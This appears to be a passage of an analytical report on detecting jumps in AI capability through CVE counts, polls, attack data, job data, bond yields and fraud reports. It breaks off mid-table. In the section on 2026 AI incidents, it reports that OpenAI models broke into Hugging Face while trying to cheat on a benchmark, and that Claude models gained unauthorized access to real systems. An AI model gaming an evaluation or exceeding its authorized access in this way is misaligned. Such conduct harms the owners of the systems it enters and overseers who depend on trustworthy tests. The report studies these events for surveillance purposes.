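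If an analyst had run the detector every year since 2024, restarting each January with the previous year's average and standard deviation, it would also have raised a false alarm in March 2024. It would have raised no alarm in 2025. Much of the rise in early 2024 came from changes in record-keeping. In December 2023, 802 of 2,658 CVEs had no severity rating, compared with only 6 of 2,582 in January 2024. The number of severe CVEs rose from 784 to 1,207 between those months, although the total fell. In February, the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVE numbers and began assigning them to thousands of old bug fixes.

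The March 2026 alarm also seems to have little to do with Mythos. Epoch AI puts the 21 organizations' monthly record before the announcement at about 490 severe CVEs, which should include March. If so, more than 2,400 of the 2,926 severe CVEs in March came from other organizations. Epoch AI notes that people were already using Mythos Preview to find bugs before April 7, which may have added to the March count. But most of the partners it names, such as Microsoft and Google, are among the 21. Other AI tools, a bulk submission or another change in reporting practice could just as well have caused the rise. The CUSUM correctly detected a change, but the timing relative to the announcement may be a coincidence.

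A detector monitoring only the 21 organizations would probably have raised an alarm on the April count, which was complete on May 1, more than three weeks after the announcement. With weekly data it might have been a little faster.

Late severity ratings are a smaller problem. On December 5, 9% of November's CVEs still had no rating, compared with 2% of March's. The alarm would still have gone off if the severe count for March had been 11% lower on April 1.

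The rise leveled off in the autumn, at around 8,000 severe CVEs a month from September through November. The latest month's total is hard to estimate before the month ends. On November 21, Epoch AI had 5,986 severe CVEs for the month. Scaling that by the number of days gives about 8,600 for the full month, about 7% more than the table showed two weeks later.

### More capability or more searching?

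Even a correct alarm does not identify what caused the rise. As with AI incidents, the count is a product of exposure, yield and reporting, and here exposure is the effort put into searching for vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in API credits for using the model, and OpenAI launched a similar program in May. A large increase in searching with an old model would also have produced more CVEs.

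Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had helped find more than 10,000 severe flaws by May 22. If the partners had spent the entire $100 million in credits on finding them, each flaw would have cost at most $10,000. Measuring the gain in capability would require the cost of finding flaws in the same code with an earlier model. Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that left the best models much room to improve, and concluded that the size of the improvement on a fixed budget is unclear.

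Comparing organizations with and without access doesn't settle the question either. From July 2025 to July 2026, severe CVEs rose 5.5-fold at Poleg's 20 vendors. Subtracting Poleg's counts from Epoch AI's totals suggests a rise of about 2.5-fold elsewhere, though this estimate is rough because the two sources use slightly different severity rules. The steeper rise among the big vendors is consistent with Glasswing having had an effect. But the program gave its partners both a better model and money to run it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. About half of the total increase also came from outside the 20 vendors.

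The curl project is the best-known case in which Mythos Preview added little. Curl is a widely used code library for transferring data, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and gave four false positives. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos would have found. That may be right for curl, but curl is among the most heavily audited codebases in the world and probably had few flaws left to find, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary software.

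The evidence about older and smaller models is conflicting. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE says that small open models can sometimes recognize flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. But recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the security company Semgrep tried to replicate the Mythos results with open models and found that discovering flaws was orders of magnitude harder than verifying them.

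Partners' reports are more favorable to the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year of its penetration testing in under three weeks. Both are judgments by companies in the program, and neither includes a comparison with an older model given the same budget.

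### The queue behind the count

CVE counts also depend on how fast people can check what a model finds. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows this for the open-source software that the company searches itself:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
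| Known to have been fixed | 629 |
| CVE records | 230 |

Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. If the model became twice as good at finding flaws, the list of candidates would grow faster, but the number of CVEs would hardly change until someone hired more reviewers. Hiring reviewers would raise the CVE count even if the model stayed the same. The autumn plateau might reflect a similar limit, although it could also mean that searchers had run out of easy flaws to find.

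A lower false-positive rate can raise the count too. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a month. It would confirm 20 flaws if 20% of the reports were real, and 94 if 94% were, as in Anthropic's reviewed sample. Confirmed flaws would rise almost fivefold even if the model were no better at spotting them. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery probably comes from fewer false positives and better judgment of which flaws are serious. That is still a gain in deployed capability, but a reader of the CVE chart would assume the model had become better at spotting flaws.

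The 230 CVE records are also a tiny part of the rise, since all organizations published more than 38,000 severe CVEs from April through October. Most of the vulnerabilities that partners found in their own products don't appear on the dashboard, and public records often omit the tool used to find a vulnerability. Resilient Cyber reported that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs that Mythos found, when only one CVE had a direct link to the program.

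*The Mythos Hype Index* (2026), an improvised warning index from the security company Barracuda, predicted that AI's effect would show up "first in attribution, then in volume and eventually in exploit timing", but volume rose first. The index allowed for this by noting that many organizations may not say which tools they used. An analyst who waited for discoveries to be credited to AI before accepting the rise would have recognized it long after it began.

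### Building exploits

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI argues that the evidence of a jump is much clearer for writing exploits than for finding flaws. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit construction, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

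Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 about equal. Epoch AI says this was because several of the comparisons used an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, and many of the benchmarks were too easy to tell the models apart. Newer, harder tests showed a gap. In one test of complete attacks on simulated networks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

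AI hacking skills had already improved before Mythos. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, revisited a set of hacking challenges that people had mostly struggled with even when they had AI help. Agents using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in under an hour.

The CVE count is an awkward measure for surveillance because it responds strongly to searching for vulnerabilities, where the gain in capability is uncertain, and only weakly to exploit construction, where the gain is clearer. If attackers used a model that was better at building exploits, the effect would show up in data on attacks.

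### What the polls could have detected

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. Edelman reports no detectable increase in the share affected (*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). This result is less reassuring if the polls could have detected only a large increase.

If a share *p₁* of people were affected in June and *p₂* in September, and each poll has an effective sample of *n*, the smallest difference with an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level is about

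*p₂ − p₁ = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].*

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a similar poll by the same partners in October, which had 2,015 respondents. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the effective sample somewhat smaller. If the incident polls were the same size, and weighting reduced each to an effective 1,600, the limits would be:

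| Share affected in June | Smallest detectable share in September | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 125% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 48% |
| 10% | 13.2% | 32% |
| 20% | 24.1% | 20% |

A common kind of incident would therefore have to rise by a fifth to a third for the polls to detect the change, and a rare one would have to more than double. The polls are good evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people, but they can't rule out a 15% rise in any kind of incident, or a doubling of a kind that affects 1 person in 100.

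The wording of the question could weaken them further. If it covered the past twelve months, the June and September answers would have nine months in common. Suppose 10% of people normally have an incident in a year and the monthly risk doubled after June. The September figure would be only about 12.3%, which is below the limit in the table. The June poll also came two months after the Mythos announcement, so its figure would already include any rise in April or May.

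The flat polls and the steep CVE curve are compatible. Glasswing gave the model to defenders, so it should mostly have led to flaws being fixed. A company can also suffer a serious intrusion without its customers noticing.

One widely shared number suggests the opposite. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) says that annualized incidents rose from 3,500 to almost 10,000 after the launches of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its only source is a post on X that credits a "Rand Group", with no link to a study, no method and no definition of an incident. The RAND study described above tested AI agents on challenges; it did not count attacks. The number can't be a count of all incidents, since criminals' ransomware sites alone listed victims at a rate of about 10,000 a year in 2026. It shouldn't count as evidence until someone produces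 the original source.

### Data on attacks

Several other data streams follow attacks more directly. They differ in how quickly they arrive, what they cover and whether they can show that AI played a part:

| Data | Typical delay | Coverage | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of exploited flaws | Days | Flaws with confirmed attacks | None |
| Honeypots | Minutes | Attackers who scan widely | Indirect, from speed and behavior |
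| Ransomware leak sites | Days to weeks | Mostly victims who did not pay | None |
| Breach notices | Weeks to months | Places that publish them | None |
| Insurance claims | Months | Insured companies | Rare |
| AI companies' misuse reports | As the company chooses | That company's models | Direct |

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, counted 246 additions by September 30, compared with 245 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by a third, from about 20 to 27. If additions followed a Poisson process, a CUSUM tuned to this rise would take between four and five months to detect it, so the catalogue is slower than the CVE count but still useful. Over the same nine months, severe CVEs ran at 2.5 times their 2025 average, so the ratio of catalogue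 additions to severe CVEs fell by about half. This would be expected if defenders had found most of the additional flaws, but it is also possible that attackers had not exploited them yet.

Time to exploitation was already falling before Mythos. Rapid7's *threat landscape report 2026* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The number of new severe flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146. To claim that the 2026 models had an effect, an analyst would need to show a break from this trend.

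This measure is also biased toward short delays in the most recent months. If an analyst in December looks at flaws published in November, any that attackers have already exploited must have a delay of about a month or less, because the slower cases haven't happened yet. Analysts can avoid this bias by using the same time window for every month, for example by measuring the share of each month's flaws that attackers exploited within 14 days.

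Ransomware shows the clearest increase in harm. Criminal groups pressure victims by naming them on leak sites. Stevenson cites a count by the insurer Travelers of 7,561 organizations named on such sites in the first nine months of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier. Most of these victims had refused to pay, so the count also depends on how many refuse. If the number of attacks stayed the same, a rise in the share of victims refusing from 50% to 70% would increase the number of names by 40%.

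Breach notices moved in the opposite direction. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit, found 5,429 published reports in the first half of 2026, 16% fewer than a year earlier. Only 21 states publish the reports they receive, and the cause of one breach in three is unknown. Counts of affected people are even less suitable than counts of reports, because a single large event would overwhelm any detector that used them. Of 343 million recorded exposures, 275 million came from the attackers' own unverified claim about Canvas, an education platform with more than 8,000 client institutions. Only 15 public filings mentioned that attack, and they confirmed about 18,400 affected people.

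Insurance data arrive late and depend on who buys cover. A risk adviser quoted by Stevenson points out that insured losses can rise because individual losses grow, the mix of insured businesses changes or more businesses buy cover. Claims per insured company, split by size and industry, would be a better series than total losses, but insurers would have to share the data.

Firms that help companies after an attack may learn of a rise in attacks sooner than insurers do. EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) reports that the response firm Sygnia counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier, while some other firms were near last year's level. On October 29 alone, Sygnia turned away as many companies as in the first half of the year. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) describes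 a similar warning about workload from Palo Alto Networks. Once these firms reach capacity, the number of cases they complete stops rising, as happens with the National Vulnerability Database's ratings. An agency should therefore ask them how many requests they received, including those they refused.

Honeypots avoid the reporting problem. A honeypot is a decoy computer that no legitimate user has reason to contact, so nearly everything it records is a scan or an attack. The operator knows how many decoys are running, which gives a measure of exposure, and the data arrive within minutes. But decoys mostly attract automated scanning. The same problem affects a figure Stevenson cites from the security company Check Point, which recorded 2,550 attempted attacks per organization per week in October, up 32% in a year, many of them automated scans. An attacker who uses a strong model against one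 chosen bank will never touch a honeypot. Operators might learn more by measuring attempts to exploit flaws within hours of their publication than by counting contacts.

Only AI companies can see directly that an attacker used their model. Anthropic has published a dataset of the techniques that attackers used. Such reports identify both the behavior and the model, which no other data stream does. But each company sees only its own services, so it misses stolen copies and open models. It also finds more misuse when it assigns more people to look for it.

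Claims from other sources about AI's share of attacks mean little without a definition of AI involvement. One example is CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. If "linked" includes attackers who used a chatbot to correct the grammar of a ransom note, the share could approach 100% without any change in what attackers can do. Several experts Stevenson interviewed thought AI was making familiar methods faster and more convincing, not creating new ones.

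### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

The public learned of the summer's most serious known AI cyber incidents because AI companies reported them. In late July, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the models chained at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It said the models had not found or exploited complex flaws in these incidents.

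None of the data streams in this section could have revealed these events. Surveillance by counting needs many similar events, and an unreleased model that breaks into one company produces only one. Three new flaws would not have stood out among July's 5,421 severe CVEs. At the rate of the first half of the year, a breach notice from Hugging Face would have been one of about 900 that month, and it might not have mentioned AI. Four intrusions would have been too few to change the results of a national poll noticeably.

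Benchmarks gave better warning in this case. Epoch AI notes that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already suggested that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. They could not show that the attack had happened, which the public learned only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

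## Labor, market and fraud data

Data on jobs, asset prices and fraud reflect the actions of millions of people, so a widespread effect of AI could change them, but a single break-in could not. These sources are limited as warnings because employers take months to change their hiring, investors can react only to what they have heard, and fraud victims rarely know whether a criminal used AI.

### Sources of job data

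The United States has several kinds of job data, and none is fast, detailed and representative at once:

| Source | Frequency and usual delay | Revisions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll companies' records | Monthly, a few weeks | When job codes or the set of firms change | Clients are not a random sample of employers |
| Online job postings | Daily, a few days | When sites remove duplicates | An advertisement is not a hire |
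| Official household survey | Monthly, about three weeks | Mainly from new population estimates | Few respondents in any one occupation |
| Official employer survey | Monthly, about three weeks | Twice within two months, then yearly | No age or occupation |
| Unemployment insurance tax records | Quarterly, about five months | Small | No occupation |

Revisions to jobs data can be larger than the effect an analyst is looking for. According to Korn Ferry's *More Evidence of a ‘White-Collar Recession’*, the government lowered its count of jobs for March 2024 by 818,000. More than 500,000 of these were professional jobs, or about 42,000 a month when spread over a year. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that finance, information, and professional and business services have lost an average of 19,000 jobs a month since April 2023. An analyst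 using the first published figures could easily have missed a decline of that size.

Even the date of the peak is uncertain. The June 2026 Axios article puts it in April 2023, but Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (February 2026) puts it in November 2022. The difference may come from revisions or slightly different definitions. It matters because ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the earlier date makes AI look like an obvious cause.

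### The smallest change the household survey could show

The household survey (the Current Population Survey) records both age and occupation, but its sample is small. If it reaches 50,000 employed people a month, an occupation with 1% of US employment, or about 1.6 million workers, would have 500 respondents.

Three quarters of the households in one month's survey are also in the next month's, which makes changes easier to measure than if the samples were separate. If most of these people stay in the same occupation, the correlation *r* between the two months' estimates is about 0.65. With *n* respondents in the occupation, the smallest change that the survey has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is about

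*2.8 × √[2(1 − r) / n].*

| Group | Respondents | Smallest detectable monthly change |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation with 5% of employment | 2,500 | 4.7% |
| Occupation with 1% of employment | 500 | 10.5% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the smaller occupation, if they are 8% of it | 40 | 37% |

About 170,000 people would have to leave the smaller occupation in one month before the survey could reliably show it. The survey's weighting and clustering make the true detection limits somewhat higher. Comparing whole-year averages lowers the limit for that occupation only to about 7%, because the survey interviews the same households up to eight times.

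### Young workers in payroll records

Payroll records avoid most of this sampling error. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover the same set of firms from January 2021 through June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

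Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and neither did total employment.

Several checks support a role for AI. The decline was strongest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and it did not follow the same pattern where they mostly use Claude to assist their own work. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference.

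Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young workers' employment fell about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since language models are good at what colleges teach.

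The size of the effect nationally is also uncertain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey. The survey estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point gap in the opposite direction. The two sources agree closely within professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and disagree most in education, health and public administration.

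### Would a detector have found a break?

The timing is the weakest part of the case for using these data as a warning, because the relative decline in young workers' employment did not speed up after November 2022. Their employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, at about 0.45 points a month. The next 17 points took 43 months, or 0.40 points a month.

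The decline therefore did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level, and the decline continued past it. This is a reasonable argument for a new cause, but a detector of changes in slope would not have gone off in November 2022, and a detector of falls in level could have gone off well before then, while the pandemic rise was reversing.

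The payroll data also don't show the faster progress in AI since late 2025. The gap on the kept-pace measure grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, but this was slower growth than before. It widened by about 0.36 percentage points a month over that period, compared with about 0.47 before July 2025. Employers may not have reacted yet.

In the full study, the comparison of the most and least exposed fifths has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a gap of about 7 points would be statistically significant. If the analyst started from the old level in November 2022 and the gap grew by a steady 0.42 points a month, it would have reached that size after 17 months, in April 2024. The first version of the study appeared in August 2025. The team now publishes monthly updates through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which should shorten the delay next time.

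### Why other researchers found stability

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that the change had begun before AI came into wide use. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by the same researchers, describes a generally stable labor market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the researchers also found no rise in the share of unemployed people who came from AI-exposed jobs.

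Kelly (2026) reports in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that the Yale researchers still saw no major effect on unemployment in June 2026 and compared AI's impact to that of the early internet.

The two sets of findings are mostly compatible. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 21-point difference in growth for that 57% amounts to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, which would hardly change the national mix of occupations. Graduates who have never had a job also have no previous occupation, so a study of unemployed people's previous jobs would miss any effect of AI on them.

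Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations with heavy AI use and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with large differences in employment among young workers and small ones in base pay. An agency that raised an alarm only when jobs and wages moved together would not have raised one for either finding.

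### Missing hires

Mass layoffs show up quickly in labor data because employment drops at once and many of the workers file unemployment claims, which the government counts every week. If employers just hire fewer people, employment falls only as existing workers leave, and the reduction in hiring doesn't directly produce any claims.

Suppose 3% of workers leave an occupation each month, and employers normally replace all of them. If employers cut hiring by a share *c*, the fall in employment after *t* months is

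*c × (1 − 0.97ᵗ).*

A 25% cut in hiring reduces employment by 0.75% after one month, 4.2% after six months and 7.7% after a year. Employment takes many years to fall by the full 25%. Laying off 5% of the staff reduces employment more in the first month than the hiring cut does in six.

Fewer hires account for the gap in the ADP data. Departures fell among young workers in both high- and low-exposure jobs. An agency could therefore learn more by tracking hires than by tracking total employment. A payroll sample of 4 million might include about 200,000 young workers in exposed jobs, with about 6,000 new hires a month. A 25% cut would remove 1,500 of these hires. Even if the monthly number had a standard deviation of 400, about five times that of a Poisson process, the drop would stand out in the first month.

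It would still not identify the cause. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates make employers cautious about expanding. Many companies had also overhired during the pandemic and could shrink by leaving jobs unfilled. Higher rates and overhiring both produce the same pattern as AI, with few layoffs and fewer openings for beginners.

Comparing occupations helps separate these causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs stayed at about 18 points. But this sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not describe office work well. The decline also continued after rates stabilized and then fell, which is probably better evidence that interest rates were not the main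 cause.

### One and a half million jobs or three

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research organization, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report its main finding, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. (RAISE US has Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners, as Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.)

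The number of missing jobs depends heavily on the baseline. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, estimates a shortfall of about 3 million using the trend from 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew by 1.9% a year. The longer baseline includes the 2008 recession, which lowers the trend. If both trend lines start from the same level in 2019, a difference of about 0.6 percentage points a year is enough to double the shortfall by 2026.

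The report's data on job postings compare industries, which gives some protection against this problem. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged. However, that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so part of the drop may be due to the end of the boom. AI can also distort postings directly by making it easier for employers to advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

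Irwin and Brown note the researchers' caution that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. Output in the white-collar sectors kept growing while employment shrank, so weak demand alone probably doesn't explain the job losses. Companies may have needed fewer people because of AI, because they were overstaffed to begin with, or both.

### How an event study works

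Financial prices have none of these publication delays. An event study tests whether prices moved unusually around a known date, such as the release of an AI model. For a stock, the analyst first estimates how its daily return *R* normally depends on the market's return *M*, then calculates the abnormal return:

*abnormal return = R − (a + bM).*

If a stock usually moves 1.5% for each 1% move in the market (*b* = 1.5, *a* = 0), and it gains 1% on a day when the market gains 2%, its abnormal return is 1% − 3% = −2%. The analyst adds up the abnormal returns over the event window and divides the total by the typical size of a chance movement, which is their daily standard deviation times the square root of the number of days.

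If a stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, chance alone gives its returns over a three-day window a standard deviation of 3.5%. A single release would have to move the stock by about 6.8% to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging over 30 releases lowers the average move needed to 1.2%, provided that the windows don't overlap and nothing else regularly happens on the same dates.

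### Bond yields around 30 model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies the method to US government bonds. The current version covers 30 release dates from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Because the windows around these dates overlap, the paper uses a regression that attributes each day's change in yields to all the releases near it.

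Long-term yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the actual releases. After correction for testing many bonds, the fall had a p-value of 0.039 for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 0.132 for windows of 30 days. A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the same two windows.

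The fall in yields was significant only for the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier (p = 0.007 for the shorter window). But an analyst can identify these releases only after seeing how the forecasts changed. Dropping two or three well-chosen dates can also make the result insignificant.

New data partly support the study's finding. Its first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 releases that forecasters took as signs of faster progress had a similar effect, although a single year is too short for a precise estimate.

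Stocks responded less. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, showed a clear pattern around the releases. Investors may have expected most of the releases, in which case share prices already reflected a good model.

### What real interest rates should do

It is surprising that yields fell, because a well-known argument predicts that they should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, reason that people who expect to be much richer have less need to save. People who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason to save too. Either belief should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a standard model,

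*real interest rate ≈ δ + h + γg − ½γ²σ².*

Here δ is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless, *g* is expected growth in consumption and σ is the uncertainty about that growth. The factor γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If γ is 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by one point.

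In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They reasoned that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In the second case, market data would be no help for surveillance until it was too late.

The formula also allows rates to fall, because people save more when they are more uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of this effect. In their simple model, with γ at 2, the average release either lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by 0.098 points. Either would be an odd conclusion for investors to draw from good news about AI.

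Other explanations don't require it. AI's gains may go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and bid up bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* introduces the idea that AI may also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a different model and again predicts higher interest rates well before any breakthrough. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), in which yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Because these sources disagree so much about the direction, an agency could not say beforehand whether a rise or a fall in yields should set off an alarm.

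The expected signal would be small even if Chow and colleagues' theory were exactly right. Suppose investors raise their estimate of the chance that money will be worthless in 30 years from 10% to 15%. The yield on a 30-year bond should then rise by −ln(0.85/0.90)/30, or 0.19 percentage points. If the yield moves by 0.06 points on a typical day, it will drift that far by chance in about ten trading days.

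### Could prices reveal a secret jump?

Prices can reflect private information if people who have it trade on it. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the model releases. Some outside testers had early access to the models, so information about them may have spread. Two or three weeks of warning before a release would be valuable.

But the analyst has to know the release date to find the pattern. Without it, the analyst would have to recognize a fall of around 0.1 points in a yield that can easily move 0.3 points over six weeks for other reasons. Averaging over 30 known dates can reveal an effect too small to detect on any single unknown date.

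A secret jump also leaves the fewest people with information to trade on. Criminals with a stolen model would have more profitable uses for it than buying bonds, and a company's staff often can't legally trade on its secrets. Markets can be slow to react even to public information. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on January 27.

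Individual stocks may be more useful for showing effects that only one business has noticed. In May 2023 the homework-help company Chegg told investors that ChatGPT was hurting its growth in new customers, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. Chegg knew this from its own sales figures, which nobody outside the company could see. Companies report such figures every quarter, so an unannounced jump in AI capability that damaged a listed company's business might become visible within one to four months. The share price would add little to the company's announcement, except to show that investors took it seriously.

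### Fraud reports

AI can help criminals write convincing messages, imitate voices and run many conversations at once. Fraud data might therefore show a gain in persuasion or automation that would not appear in counts of software flaws.

In the United States, fraud victims can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FBI center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, about 2% fewer than in 2023, but reported losses rose by 33% to $16.6 billion. The FTC received about 2.6 million fraud reports in both years, while reported losses rose by 25% to $12.5 billion.

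Among people who reported fraud to the FTC, the share who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. This share is more interesting for surveillance than the total because it is closer to a success rate. If scams became more persuasive, more of the people who encountered one would lose money. The share could also rise if people stopped reporting failed attempts, or if a bank that handles many losses began sending its complaints to the FTC.

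At 50,000 reports a week, the main difficulty is deciding what an alarm means. Random noise is a minor problem, since a Poisson count of that size has a standard deviation of less than half a percent of its mean.

In a 2017 US government survey, only 14% of fraud victims had told the police. If a news campaign raised that rate to 18%, reports would rise by 29% with no additional fraud. Victim surveys avoid this problem, but they are slow, and they need very large samples because few people are victims in any one year (1.25% in the 2017 survey). If two surveys each had an effective sample of 35,000, the victimization rate would have to rise by about 19% between them to give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

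Banks see fraud that victims don't report. They must file a suspicious-activity report with the US Treasury within 30 days of detecting a suspicious transaction above a threshold, usually $5,000, or within 60 days if they have no suspect. The Treasury's financial crime unit received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. Trained staff write the reports and describe the method in free text, so the reports would suit the text scans that New York uses for emergency visits. But they are confidential, and outsiders see only summaries.

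In November 2024 the same unit asked banks to add a key term to reports that involve deepfakes. The term makes these cases easy to count, but because it was new, the count started near zero, and an early rise would mostly reflect banks learning to use it.

### Labels that fail when the technology improves

A fraud report can mention AI only if someone recognized it. Victims may blame AI for an ordinary scam, or not realize that the voice on the phone was artificial. Reports become less reliable at identifying AI use as capability rises, because better fakes are harder to recognize.

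Suppose criminals commit 1,000 cloned-voice frauds a month and half of the victims realize the voice was cloned. If every victim reported the fraud, an agency would count 500 AI frauds. A better model then raises the number of frauds to 1,500, but only a quarter of the victims recognize the clone. The agency's count falls to 375 even though the actual number has risen by half.

A better signal would be the kinds of fraud that AI should affect, such as calls that imitate a relative and scams in languages that earlier models wrote badly, whether or not anyone mentions AI. Reports of stolen paper checks could serve as a comparison, since press attention or a weak economy should raise them too, but AI should affect them less.

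### Earliest plausible detection

The estimates below assume that somebody monitors each source continuously, with a baseline and threshold fixed in advance. They start when companies or criminals begin using the new capability, and they are rough:

| Source | Change it could show | Earliest plausible detection |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly unemployment claims | Sudden layoffs across a large field | 1–2 months |
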